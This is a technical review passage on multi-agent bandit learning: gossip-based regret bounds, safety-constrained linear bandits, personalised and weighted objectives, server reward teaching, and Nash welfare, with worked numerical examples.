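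Exploring with probability 1/T adds at most 1 to the regret over the whole horizon. Its purpose is to keep every probability above 1/(KT), and therefore every estimate below KT. Such estimates can still be enormous, but gossip shrinks errors exponentially, so their size adds only a logarithmic factor to the length of a block. The prescribed length is

B = ⌈ln((KT)⁶ √(14N)) / ((1 − 1/√2)√ρ)⌉,

which leaves every agent within 2B/(KT)⁵ of the exact average. To calculate it, the agents need to know T, N and ρ in advance.

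### Where the two terms come from

The proof compares the agents with an imaginary learner that receives the exact network averages. The agents' policies are so close to this learner's that the difference adds only a constant to the regret. In particular, the learner is never more than three times as likely as any agent to play a given arm, so the large estimates are again rare enough to be harmless.

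The imaginary learner's regret has a starting cost of order log K/η and a second part equal to η times the sum over blocks of

Σ_k p̄(k) E[z̄(k)²],

up to a constant. Here p̄ is its policy, and z̄(k) is the network's average estimate of arm k's total loss in the block. This sum over arms is at most B² + 3KB/N. The B² arises because an arm can lose up to B in a block. The other term is the noise from drawing arms at random, which shrinks with N because the agents draw independently. With T/B blocks, the second part is of order η(B + 3K/N)T, and choosing η to balance the two parts gives the published bound

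R_i(T) ≤ 2√(2 log K (B + 3K/N) T) + 10.

Since B is proportional to ρ^(−1/2) up to logarithms, Qiu and colleagues summarise the rate as

√((ρ^(−1/2) + K/N)T).

A slow network thus costs a factor of ρ^(−1/4), as in the corrected bound for stochastic linear rewards and for the same reason.

The printed proof includes the initial term log K/η only once, although two copies of the learner are running. Including it twice makes the bound about 50% larger for the stated η. Using a standard, tighter inequality for exponential weights and a different η would more than offset this increase.

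### The bound on a cycle of 50 agents

On the 50-agent cycle, ρ is about 0.0053 and ρ^(−1/2) is about 13.8. The noise term K/N reaches 13.8 at about 690 arms. With ten arms, K/N is 0.2, so almost all of the regret in the bound comes from slow communication.

Adding agents can then make each agent's bound worse. On a cycle, ρ^(−1/2) grows in proportion to N while K/N falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best cycle size is therefore six agents for ten arms and 50 agents for about 690 arms. On a complete network, where ρ is 1, adding agents keeps helping noticeably until there are about as many agents as arms.

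The rate leaves out constants and logarithms that matter in practice. For ten arms and a million rounds, the logarithm in the formula for B is about 100 and the denominator is 0.0212, so a block lasts 4,709 rounds. An agent therefore uses only about 210 policies in the million rounds, and feedback doesn't affect its choices during the first 9,418. With the theorem's constants, the noise term overtakes the communication term only at about 120,000 arms, rather than 690.

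The table gives upper bounds on the average regret per round for ten arms on this cycle. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The retuned version of FedExp3 uses γ = 2ηCK.

| Algorithm | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ | T = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedExp3, as published | 3.4 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FedExp3, retuned | 0.61 | 0.061 | 0.0061 |
| Block method, as published | 0.29 | 0.033 | 0.0037 |

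With ten arms, the block method's regret bound is about half that of the retuned FedExp3. Its advantage grows with the number of arms, because a slow network multiplies the effect of the number of arms on FedExp3's bound but not on the block method's. With 1,000 arms and 10⁸ rounds, the bound is 1.06 for FedExp3 and 0.064 for the block method.

The blocks are so long partly because the proof requires a tiny gossip error, below 10⁻³¹ for ten arms and a million rounds. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. An error of 10⁻⁵ would be enough if one step of the proof used the expected size of the estimates instead of their largest possible size. The blocks would then last about 1,800 rounds, and the bound would fall from 0.29 to 0.18 per round.

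### What no algorithm can avoid

To show that the rate is optimal up to logarithms, Qiu and colleagues combine two constructions, each of which forces one of the terms.

The communication term comes from a construction by Yi and Vojnovic. They take a network with two groups of agents, each a quarter of the network, that are at least D links apart. Only the first group has losses. The adversary draws new losses every D + 1 rounds and keeps them fixed in between, so by the time news of them reaches the second group, they have already changed. An agent in the second group is effectively making T/(D + 1) decisions, each of which counts for D + 1 rounds. For long horizons and many arms, its regret can be forced to at least about

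¼ √((D + 1) T log K / 2).

The factor ¼ is the first group's share of the network. In some networks D is of order ρ^(−1/2), which gives the communication term. Seeing the losses of all arms would not help the agent, because the information would still arrive too late.

The same idea gives a figure for the 50-agent cycle. Suppose that every nine rounds a fair coin flip sets each arm's loss to 0 or 1 for 35 neighbouring agents, while the other 15 agents' losses are always zero. The agent in the middle of the 15 is eight links from the nearest agent with losses, so information about each flip always reaches it too late to use. With ten arms and a million rounds, its expected regret is about 1,600 whatever algorithm it uses. The block method's published upper bound is about 295,000, roughly 180 times as much, so there is plenty of room for improvement even though the rate is optimal.

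The noise term comes from considering a complete network in which all agents have the same losses. Together, the agents see only N losses per round. Qiu and colleagues use Seldin and colleagues' result that a learner with N observations per round has a worst-case regret of at least order √(KT/N). Slower communication cannot make the problem easier, so this lower bound applies to other networks too.

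Yi and Vojnovic proposed a different noise term, √(KT/(1 + d_i)), where d_i is agent i's number of neighbours. If it applied to large cycles with enough arms, it would contradict the block method's upper bound, which has N in place of 1 + d_i. Their proof limits the information in each message to roughly what the neighbour's own choice reveals. A gossip message is more informative because it combines estimates from agents much further away.

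The optimality result concerns the worst network for a given ρ, and some networks may allow lower regret. One example is a network of two complete groups of 25 agents joined by a single link, with gossip weights of 1/26. Any agent can reach any other in three steps, but ρ^(−1/2) is at least 18 because so little weight crosses that link. The argument based on delayed information gives only a small lower bound here, so agents that forwarded their estimates directly might have lower regret than the gossip rate suggests.

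### Linear losses

Qiu and colleagues extend the block method to linear losses. In each round, the adversary picks a vector θ_{i,t} for each agent, and an action a gives that agent a loss of ⟨a, θ_{i,t}⟩, which lies between −1 and 1. There are K actions with d features each, and K can be much larger than d.

After playing action a and seeing the loss ℓ, an agent can estimate its vector as

θ̂ = M⁻¹ a ℓ, with M = Σ_k p(k) a_k a_kᵀ.

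This estimate is correct on average and consists of only d numbers, but its entries can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of gossip rounds guarantees an accurate average. The agents could instead gossip the estimated loss of every action, which they can keep bounded with some exploration, but each message would then contain K numbers.

A volumetric spanner solves both problems. It is a small set of actions such that every other action is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to at most 1. Suppose the actions are 1,000 points on the unit circle, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a spanner. The action (0.6, 0.8), for instance, has weights 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1. The agents gossip two estimated losses and calculate the other 998 from them. The limit on the weights ensures that the error in each calculated loss is no larger than the error in the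 whole vector of gossiped losses.

A spanner with at most 3d actions always exists, and agents can compute it efficiently before they start. Each message therefore contains at most 3d numbers, however many actions there are.

Up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with √T, the regret of each agent is at most of order

√((ρ^(−1/2) + 1/N) d T),

while the lower bound is of order √((ρ^(−1/2) + d/N)T). Because ρ^(−1/2) is never below 1, the 1/N hardly matters, and the upper bound does not improve as more agents join unless they also speed up the network. The two bounds differ by at most a factor of √d, or about 4.5 for 20 features.

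Qiu and colleagues suspect that the block approach causes this gap, and their proof shows where it arises. The learning rule is stable only if η times a block's total estimated loss stays between −1 and 1. A single estimate can be as large as 3d/β, where β is the probability of exploring the spanner. Each block sums B estimates, so β has to be 3Bdη. This exploration can increase the regret by order BdηT, whereas the rest of the proof contributes only ηBT + ηdT/N. Without the extra exploration, the upper bound would match the lower bound up to logarithms.

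With K separate arms and non-negative losses, the problem does not arise, because exponential weights remain stable however large a positive estimate is.

### Small losses and stochastic losses

The worst-case rate is pessimistic if some arm performs well throughout. Let L* be the total network loss of the best fixed arm. By adding a penalty to the learning rule that keeps probabilities away from zero, Qiu and colleagues obtain regret of order

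√(ρ^(−1/2) L*) + √(KL*/N) + ρ^(−1/2) + K/N,

up to logarithms. If the best arm's average loss is 0.01, the first two terms are a tenth of their worst-case size. The learning rates depend on L*, but agents that do not know it can start with a guess and double it when necessary. The third term limits the benefit on slow networks. It stands for B log K, which is about 10,800 for ten arms and a million rounds on the 50-agent cycle.

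Another version of the learning rule handles both adversarial and stochastic losses, and the agents do not have to know which they face. Researchers call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee. For adversarial losses, the rate is the same as before. If each agent's losses come from fixed distributions and one arm has the lowest average, each agent's regret is of order

(B/N) Σ_k log(T/B)/Δ_k + Σ_k B²/(Δ_k log K) + B² log K.

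Because B itself contains a logarithm of T, the regret grows as log² T instead of the usual log T. The middle term is also proportional to 1/ρ.

Qiu and colleagues compare this with two earlier stochastic bounds. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Fully Distributed Communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines arm elimination with an unbiased estimate of the network average, and its agents need messages beyond standard gossip. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues' agents only gossip, but each arm has the same expected reward for every agent. The table shows the bounds for each agent. The last column gives the value of the network term for ten arms on the 50-agent cycle, with all gaps equal to 0.1 and T = 10⁶, leaving out constants, including those in B.

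| Work | Expected rewards | Messages | Learning term | Network term | Network term on the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Different | Gossip only | (B/N) Σ_k log(T/B)/Δ_k | Σ_k B²/(Δ_k log K) | 3,000,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different | Gossip and extra messages | Σ_k log T/(NΔ_k) | K√N/ρ | 13,500 |
| Martínez-Rubio and colleagues | Identical | Gossip only | Σ_k log T/(NΔ_k) | ρ^(−1/2) K log N | 540 |

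Agents that picked arms at random would each lose only 90,000 in this example, so the best-of-both-worlds bound is uninformative for stochastic losses at this horizon. The learning terms are about 4,100 for Qiu and colleagues and 25 for the other two.

The extra messages may explain much of the difference between the first two rows, but the block method, unlike the other algorithms, also has to protect against an adversary. A good stochastic rate does not require frequent or long messages. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits with Efficient Bit-Level Communications* (2025) gives regret of order log T / N per agent while reducing both the communication rounds and the bits sent.

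Hu and colleagues call their algorithm's regret near-optimal for both stochastic and adversarial losses. But Qiu and colleagues leave open the best possible stochastic rate for agents that have different rewards and communicate only by gossip. A matching lower bound would show that the 1/ρ and the second logarithm in their bound are unavoidable.

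## Can the agents learn while keeping every action acceptable?

The algorithms described so far let agents try any action, however bad. Afsharrad and his coauthors add two safety requirements to the linear problem with a common action. One limits the network's average cost, and the other requires every action's reward to be at least a set fraction of a baseline's. As in MA-LinUCB, the agents all repeat the same action while they average the results by gossip.

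### A limit on the average cost

In MA-OPLB, the 2024 algorithm by Afsharrad and colleagues, each agent i has a reward parameter and a cost parameter ω_i, and it observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. The network must keep the expected cost ⟨x, ω⟩ at or below a known threshold τ from the first round, where ω is the average of the agents' cost parameters. For the fashion brand, τ could be the budget per promotion, averaged over all influencers.

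The agents do not know ω, so they assume the worst about costs. An action passes the safety test if

⟨x, ω̂⟩ + β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ τ,

where ω̂ is the estimate of ω. As long as the confidence region contains ω, no action that passes can exceed the limit. Among these actions, the agent chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward. This combination comes from OPLB, a single-learner algorithm that Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, introduced.

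The agents also need one action x₀ they already know is safe, with a cost c₀ below τ, because they must respect the limit before they have any data. They then explore outwards from x₀ in small steps. This would not work with separate arms. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) points out that pulling a safe arm gives no information about the cost of any other arm.

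For a two-dimensional example, let the actions be all vectors of length at most 1, with μ = (1, 0), ω = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 0.5. The zero vector is the safe action, with a cost of 0. The action with the highest reward, (1, 0), has a cost of 0.6, which exceeds τ. Suppose β = 1, the agents' estimate of ω is exact, and they have explored both directions equally, so V is a multiple of the identity matrix. The table shows how more actions pass the test as this multiple grows.

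| Multiple | Longest step along (1, 0) that passes | Best action that passes | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | (0.42, −0.56) | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.45 | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.63 | (0.94, −0.33) | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.71 | (0.97, −0.23) | 0.97 |
| No uncertainty | 0.83 | (0.99, −0.12) | 0.99 |

MA-OPLB limits the average cost of a random policy, not the cost of each action. With a limit of τ = 0.5, a policy can choose with equal probability between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1, so the network would exceed the limit half of the time. Because the agents repeat each action for a whole episode, on the 50-agent cycle they would exceed it for at least 46 rounds in a row. If the action set is convex, the agents can avoid this by playing the policy's average action, which has the same expected reward and cost.

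The limit also applies only to expected costs. If an action's expected cost is exactly τ, noise pushes the observed cost above τ in about half the rounds. *Safety by Design* (2026) studies a stricter requirement for a single learner, whose realised cost must stay below the threshold with high probability.

### Why a small safety margin raises regret

The usual regret proof requires the optimal action x* to be among the options. With a cost limit, x* often costs exactly τ, as in the example. Its pessimistic cost then stays above τ while any uncertainty remains, so the agents can approach x* but never play it.

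OPLB and MA-OPLB compensate by being more optimistic about rewards than about costs. Let u = ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}. The pessimistic cost of x* is at most τ + 2βu, so a mixture of x₀ and x* passes the test if the share of x* is at most

(τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2βu).

The mixture earns less than x*, and its optimistic reward has to make up the difference. This works if the reward radius is at least

1 + 2(r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

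times β, where r* and r₀ are the expected rewards of x* and x₀. MA-OPLB assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and uses the factor 1 + 2/(τ − c₀). The regret bound grows with this factor, because a wider reward region allows larger mistakes.

The factor is 5 when the margin τ − c₀ is 0.5, and 21 when the margin is 0.1. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) replace the 2 in the numerator with 2(1 − r₀), which makes the factor smaller when the safe action's reward r₀ is high. If r₀ is 0.8, the two factors fall to 1.8 and 5.

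Some loss from a small margin is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over long enough horizons, every algorithm has regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) on some problem. For r₀ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, this is about 240. This lower bound does not grow with T, whereas the upper bound multiplies √T by about 100 in the same case. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives matching bounds for a single learner whose actions also affect its future situation. In these bounds, the margin of the initial baseline similarly appears only in a term that does not grow with T, although another margin parameter divides √T.

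Allowing some violations removes the dependence on the margin. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) compares single-learner methods that forbid violations with those that allow them. The first kind needs a known safe action, and its regret grows as the margin shrinks. The second needs neither a safe action nor a margin, but its regret and total violation can both grow as √T.

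If the agents do not know c₀, they can first play x₀ repeatedly to estimate it. For a single learner, this adds regret that is only logarithmic in T but grows as 1/(τ − c₀)². OPLB also uses a known c₀ to ensure that x₀ always passes the safety test. MA-OPLB as printed omits this step, so x₀ could fail the test in early rounds unless it is the zero vector.

### A minimum share of a baseline's reward

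MA-SCLUCB, the 2025 algorithm by Afsharrad and colleagues, has no separate cost. Instead, every action must satisfy

⟨x, μ⟩ ≥ (1 − α)r_b,

where r_b is the expected reward of a baseline action x_b, such as the product the brand already promotes, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, every action must earn at least 80% of the baseline's reward. Good rounds cannot make up for bad ones.

An action passes the safety test if its pessimistic reward is high enough:

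⟨x, μ̂⟩ − β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ (1 − α)r_b.

Early on, few or no actions may pass. The agents then play a cautious action,

(1 − m)x_b + mζ, with m = αr_b/(S + r_b),

where ζ is a random vector of length 1 and S bounds the length of μ. In the worst case, ζ earns −S, and the mixture still earns (1 − m)r_b − mS = (1 − α)r_b. The mixture is therefore safe whatever the direction of ζ, and the random part lets the agents explore. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, developed this method for a single learner.

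In one of their simulations, μ = (0.5, 0.4) and the baseline action is (0.6, 0.5), which earns 0.5. With α = 0.2, the minimum acceptable reward is 0.4. With S = 1, m is 1/15 and the cautious action earns 0.467 on average. The best action on the unit disc earns 0.640.

The agents stop playing cautious actions once some action passes the safety test and the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least

(2Lβ/D)², with D = g + αr_b.

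Here g is the gap between the rewards of x* and the baseline. If the baseline changes over time, the algorithm uses bounds on its reward and gap. The eigenvalue condition means the agents have explored every direction well enough for x* to pass the test. Unlike with a cost limit, this eventually happens, because x* earns D more than the minimum. The agents therefore do not need extra optimism, and the margin does not multiply the √T term.

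The eigenvalue condition is needed for the regret proof, not for safety. Any action that passes the test is safe with high probability, so an algorithm could start playing such actions earlier.

### How cheap is safety?

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that "safety is cheap" because cautious episodes add regret of only about d log T / N. Their bound on the number of these episodes is

(2Lβ/(mσD))² + (2H²/(m⁴σ⁴))ℓ + (2LHβ/(m³σ³D))√(8ℓ),

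where H = 2m(1 − m)L + 2m², ℓ = log(2d/δ), and σ² is the smallest variance of ζ in any direction, which is 1/d for a uniformly random direction.

The claim holds with respect to T, because the number of cautious episodes grows only logarithmically while the main term of the regret grows as √T. But the constants are large. In the example with the baseline of 0.5, the 2025 paper's simulation settings give a bound of about 677,000 cautious episodes for 100 agents. With these settings, the bound on regret from caution exceeds the bound on regret from learning for about the first eight million episodes.

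The bound does not imply the factor of 1/N. Its first term would fall as 1/N if all of β shrank as 1/√N, but most of β does not depend on N when ν is fixed. The second term contains neither β nor N. The table compares the published radius with the rescaled one from the section on common actions, which uses ν = 1/N and smaller gossip errors. The last column shows roughly when the smallest eigenvalue would reach its threshold if it grew at its average rate.

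| Agents | Bound with published radius | Bound with rescaled radius | Estimated episodes with rescaled radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 695,000 | 388,000 | 172,000 |
| 100 | 677,000 | 62,000 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 676,000 | 45,000 | 18 |

With the published radius, using 10,000 agents instead of one reduces the bound by only 3%. Rescaling the radius helps, but the second term keeps the bound above 43,000. The estimates in the last column do fall as 1/N, so the claimed saving may be achievable with a rescaled radius and a sharper proof.

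### When the baseline's reward is unknown

MA-SCLUCB assumes that all agents know the baseline's average reward across the network, for instance from historical data. This is a strong assumption when the network is new or some agents have never tried the baseline.

A single learner can manage without knowing the baseline's reward. In a variant of their algorithm, Moradipari and colleagues require an action's lowest plausible reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's highest plausible reward. This increases the bound on cautious rounds by a factor of roughly (2 − α)², or 3.24 for α = 0.2. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (Lin and Moothedath, 2024) also covers unknown baseline rewards, for agents that work on different but related tasks and share estimates through a server. Its regret bound has the same order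 whether or not the agents know these rewards.

### The average can hide harm to one agent

Both constraints apply only to the network average. Suppose there are ten agents, τ = 0.5, and an action has a cost of 0.44 for each of nine agents and 1 for the tenth. The average cost is 0.496, so the action satisfies the limit even though the tenth agent's cost is twice τ in every round.

The same can happen with a baseline. Suppose nine agents have the parameter (0.5, 0.6) and the tenth has (0.5, 0). The baseline action (1, 0) gives every agent 0.5, so with α = 0.2 the average must be at least 0.4. The global optimum on the unit disc, about (0.68, 0.73), gives the nine agents 0.78 each and the tenth 0.34, for an average of 0.736. The algorithm would settle on this action and leave the tenth agent permanently below 0.4.

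A separate constraint for each agent would prevent this. In the example, the best common action that gives everyone at least 0.4 is (0.8, 0.6), with an average reward of 0.724, so protecting the tenth agent would reduce the average by only 0.012 per round. But the agents would need to share more than averages, and each constraint would depend on a single agent's rewards, without averaging to reduce the noise. With several cost limits, the smallest margin determines the regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove.

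Existing work with individual constraints covers easier cases. Amani and Thrampoulidis require each agent's action to be safe, but their agents have the same parameters, so an action that is safe for one is safe for all. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies a baseline constraint to each task separately, and the tasks do not have to agree on a common action.

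### Simulations of networks with constraints

Afsharrad and colleagues tested both algorithms on synthetic data with two features and, in the main experiments, 100 agents.

| | MA-OPLB | MA-SCLUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Random networks, probability of each link | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | Not tested |
| Regular networks, neighbours per agent | 4, 16, 64, 99 | 4, 16, 64, 99 |
| Safety requirement | Average cost at most 0.5 | α = 0.2; also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 on complete networks |
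| Reported violations | None | None |

Both algorithms had lower regret on better-connected networks. With MA-OPLB, the cost also approached the limit faster on these networks, because the agents completed more episodes and could rule out high costs sooner. With MA-SCLUCB, a smaller α led to higher regret, as expected. In the example above, halving α to 0.1 multiplies the first term of the bound on cautious episodes by about 6.4.

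The absence of violations is encouraging, but rewards and costs in the tests were exactly linear, so the results do not show whether the constraints would hold if the linear model were only approximately right. The MA-SCLUCB results are also averages over 50 runs, which could hide a violation in a single run.

The settings of the MA-OPLB simulations also do not fully match the theory. The best safe action earns about 3.54, but the theorem assumes rewards of at most 1. If the safe action is the zero vector, the proof would need a reward radius of about 15β to guarantee optimism, but the algorithm's formula gives 5β.

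For MA-SCLUCB, the published radius seems too wide to produce the reported results. The agents' parameters are random vectors from the unit ball, so the average over 100 agents typically has a length of about 0.07, and no action can earn more than about that. The smallest eigenvalue of V would then have to reach at least 9,900 before the agents could stop being cautious. It can grow by at most 0.5 per episode, or about 5,000 over the roughly 10,000 episodes that 20,000 rounds allow. Yet the paper reports that the agents reached the optimistic phase, so the simulations presumably used a narrower radius or larger parameters.

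Both simulations also used the flat-faced relaxation described earlier instead of choosing actions exactly. The exact problem involves maximising a convex function, which is generally hard, although the 2025 paper calls the problem convex. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2023) applies the relaxation only to the reward parameter. The cost test still uses the exact ellipsoid, so the relaxation does not weaken safety.

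## What if the agents want something other than the average?

Maximising the average treats a unit of reward as worth the same to every agent, gives every agent equal weight and lets one agent's gain make up for another's loss. Choosing this objective is a choice about whose interests count, unless the agents' rewards differ only because of measurement bias.

Suppose three agents have to choose one of three arms together:

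| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Reward of the worst-off agent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Product of the rewards | 0.090 | 0.192 | 0.125 |

Arm A has the highest average, arm B the highest product, and arm C the highest reward for the worst-off agent.

These rankings depend on how the agents measure rewards. If agent 3's rewards doubled, perhaps because its followers press "like" twice as often, arm B would have the highest average and the highest reward for the worst-off agent. The order of the products would not change, because every product would double. But adding 0.5 to each of agent 3's rewards would give arm A the highest product without changing the order of the averages. Comparing averages therefore requires a common unit of reward, and comparing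 products requires a meaningful zero.

### The case for the average

Maximising the average also maximises total reward, which matters most when the agents can share it. Arm A earns 2.0 in total and arm B earns 1.8. If agents 1 and 2 compensated agent 3, arm A could leave each agent 0.067 better off than arm B. A brand that pays its influencers could arrange this, but their audiences cannot compensate each other.

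The average is also easier to learn because it is linear, so the agents can combine their noisy rewards first and let the noise cancel over time. This does not work for the worst-off agent's reward. If two agents each independently receive 0 or 1 with equal probability, both have an expected reward of 0.5, but the lower of their two rewards is 0.25 on average.

Linearity also lets the agents gossip one number per arm. It means they never need to mix arms at random, since no mixture can have a higher average reward than the best single arm.

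### Giving an agent's own reward extra weight

If the agents do not have to play the same arm, each can strike its own balance between its local reward and the network's. Shi, Shen and Yang (2021), in *Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Personalization*, give client i the objective

μ′_i(k) = α θ_i(k) + (1 − α) μ(k),

where θ_i(k) is the client's own expected reward from arm k, μ(k) is the average over all clients, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 every client looks for the global optimum, and with α = 1 each faces a separate bandit problem.

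In the table above, agent 3 should play arm A if α is below 0.18, arm B if it is between 0.18 and 0.5, and arm C if it is above 0.5. Agents 1 and 2 should play arm A whatever α is. If all three had to play the same arm, α would not affect which arm had the highest total, because the average of μ′_i(k) over the agents is always μ(k). The personalised objective therefore helps agent 3 only if agents can choose different arms.

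Shi and colleagues' algorithm, PF-UCB, uses a central server and works in phases of growing length f:

1. Every client pulls each arm that at least one client is still considering (1 − α)f times. This is the global exploration.
2. Each client pulls the arms that it is still considering itself another Nαf times. This is the local exploration.
3. The clients send their averages to the server. Those that finish early play their best arm so far while they wait.
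4. Each client combines its own average with the network's and drops arms that are clearly worse for its mixed objective.

Clients divide the pulls in proportion to the weights in the objective. With four clients and α = 0.5, a client's own reward has a total weight of 0.625 and each other client's has 0.125, a ratio of five to one. If f is 100, the client pulls an arm 250 times, and the others each pull it at least 50 times. Dividing the pulls this way keeps the variance of the mixed estimate at or below σ²/(Nf) for any α, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward.

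With phases that double in length, the total regret is at most of order

Σ_i Σ_k [α/Δ_ik + (1 − α)Δ_ik / (Nδ_k²)] log T.

Here Δ_ik is the gap of arm k under client i's mixed objective, and δ_k is the smallest such gap among clients for which arm k is not the best. The first term is the regret from local exploration, and the second is the regret from helping the client for which arm k is hardest to rule out. Suppose α is 0.5 and an arm has a gap of 0.5 for nine clients and 0.05 for a tenth. The first term then adds up to 19 log T and the second to 91 log T, so most of the regret comes from supplying information to the tenth client.

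Shi and colleagues suggest reducing this regret by making the number of pulls proportional to 1/√Δ_ik, so that clients with more to lose from an arm pull it less. The change lowered regret in a test with four clients, but Shi and colleagues have not proved that it always helps.

One experiment used film ratings, with 2,113 users divided into ten groups and 10,197 films into 40. As α increased from 0 to 1, the groups' own rewards gradually rose and the network's average reward gradually fell. The choice of α is therefore a tradeoff between the two, and the algorithm doesn't include a way to choose it.

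### Different weights for different agents

Réda and colleagues' weighted model includes the personalised objective as a special case, in which an agent gives itself a weight of α + (1 − α)/N and every other agent a weight of (1 − α)/N. In the general model, an agent can also give more weight to agents that resemble it, and it need not do so out of concern for them. For example, a hospital that only wants the best treatment for its own patients might use results from similar hospitals to find it sooner.

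In Réda and colleagues' example, the first agent values arm 1 at 0.9 and arm 2 at 0.1, while the second values them at 0.8 and 0.5. Each agent gives the other's rewards 0.9 times the weight of its own. The lower bound on the total number of pulls needed to identify both agents' best arms with an error probability of 1% is about 104, compared with 378 if each agent works alone. Most of the reduction comes from the second agent, whose gap between the two arms rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

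But this works only if the weights leave each agent's best arm unchanged. If the second agent valued arm 1 at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same weights would select arm 1 for both agents, and the second would lose 0.3 per round. The agents have to know in advance that they are similar enough.

Réda and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of c* log T, where c* comes from the division of pulls that separates every agent's arms with the least regret. The standard analysis of elimination algorithms gives an upper bound larger by a factor of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Collaborative Learning in Bandits* (Shidani and Vakili, 2023) removes this factor. In its algorithm, each agent first pulls every arm about √(log T) times and shares the results. The agents use these results to calculate how often each should pull each arm, carry out the plan, and share their results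 again. If the arms are now clearly separated, every agent settles on its best one. Otherwise, the agents switch to an elimination algorithm.

The expected number of communication rounds falls to two as T grows, but this result concerns extremely long horizons. Even at T = 10 billion, the agents would base their plan on only five pulls per arm. The algorithm also raises any estimated gap below 1/log log T to that value, which is 0.32 at this horizon and would fall to 0.1 only at about T = 10⁹⁵⁶⁶. If the true gap is 0.02, the plan will generally be too short to separate the arms, and the agents will fall back on the elimination algorithm, which has a weaker guarantee.

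### Steering agents that want only their own reward

All these methods require agents to follow a shared algorithm. In their paper on reward teaching, Shi and colleagues instead study clients that run their own bandit algorithms and care only about their own rewards. The server sees each client's chosen arm and reward, and can change the reward before the client sees it. A base station could do this by giving a phone more or less bandwidth, and a shopping platform by changing a seller's bonus. The adjusted reward must stay between 0 and 1, and the paper assumes that clients don't notice the change or try to outwit the server.

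The goal is low regret under the global parameter and a low adjustment cost, which is the sum of the absolute changes the server makes to rewards. If the server knew each arm's average reward across the network, it could replace every reward with that average. The clients would then find the global optimum, but the server would have to keep adjusting rewards forever.

Shi and colleagues' first algorithm, Teaching-After-Learning, avoids this with two stages. For clients that use UCB1, the server first reports a reward of 1 for every arm. Since all arms look equally good, the clients pull them equally often, and the server uses the true rewards to identify the global optimum. It then leaves that arm's rewards unchanged and reports 0 for every other arm. The clients gradually move to the global optimum, where the server no longer has to adjust their rewards.

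Regret and adjustment cost are both of order N log T, which is the best possible dependence on N and T for clients that use UCB1. But the bounds also contain 1/m², where m is a client's own expected reward from the global optimum, so the clients that benefit least from the global optimum are the hardest to steer towards it. A client keeps returning to an arm that gives it no reward until it has pulled that arm up to about 2 log T / m² times. Over 50,000 rounds, this is 34 pulls if m is 0.8 and about 2,200 if m is 0.1. The client also needs extra pulls to offset the first stage, when it observed a reward of 1 from every arm. If m is 0.1, each of those rewards takes nine pulls with a reward of 0 to bring the arm's average down to 0.1.

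A second algorithm, Teaching-While-Learning, starts reporting 0 for an arm as soon as the server has ruled it out. This shortens both stages, and the algorithm's bound depends on each arm's own gap instead of the smallest gap.

In the main tests, five clients chose among five arms for 50,000 rounds, and the global optimum was the favourite of only two clients. Both algorithms steered clients that used UCB1, other common bandit rules or a mixture of them, and the second algorithm did better with UCB1 clients. Results with Thompson sampling, which picks arms at random according to how likely they are to be best, were unstable when the server reported 1 for every arm in the learning stage but stable when it reported 0.

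The adjustment cost does not include what the clients give up. One client in the test valued its favourite arm at 0.9 and the global optimum at 0.4. The server makes the alternatives look worse but does not compensate the client for the difference. Shi and colleagues note that the teaching stage is mathematically the same as a data-poisoning attack, in which an attacker changes rewards to push a learner towards a chosen arm. Unlike the attacker, their server has to discover the target first, and chooses it for the benefit of the network.

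### Protecting a minority with Nash welfare

Hossain, Micha and Shah, in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, change the shared objective. In their example with ten agents and two arms, four agents receive 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, while the other six receive the reverse. Maximising the average means always playing the second arm, so those four agents never receive anything.

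Their alternative is Nash social welfare, the product of the agents' expected rewards. They also let the learner choose a probability for each arm. In the example, playing the first arm with probability p gives a product of p⁴(1 − p)⁶, which is highest at p = 0.4.

| Objective | Probability of the first arm | Expected reward of the four | Expected reward of the six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
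| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Nash welfare | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Nash welfare protects the minority at the price of a 13% lower average, and still gives the larger group more influence.

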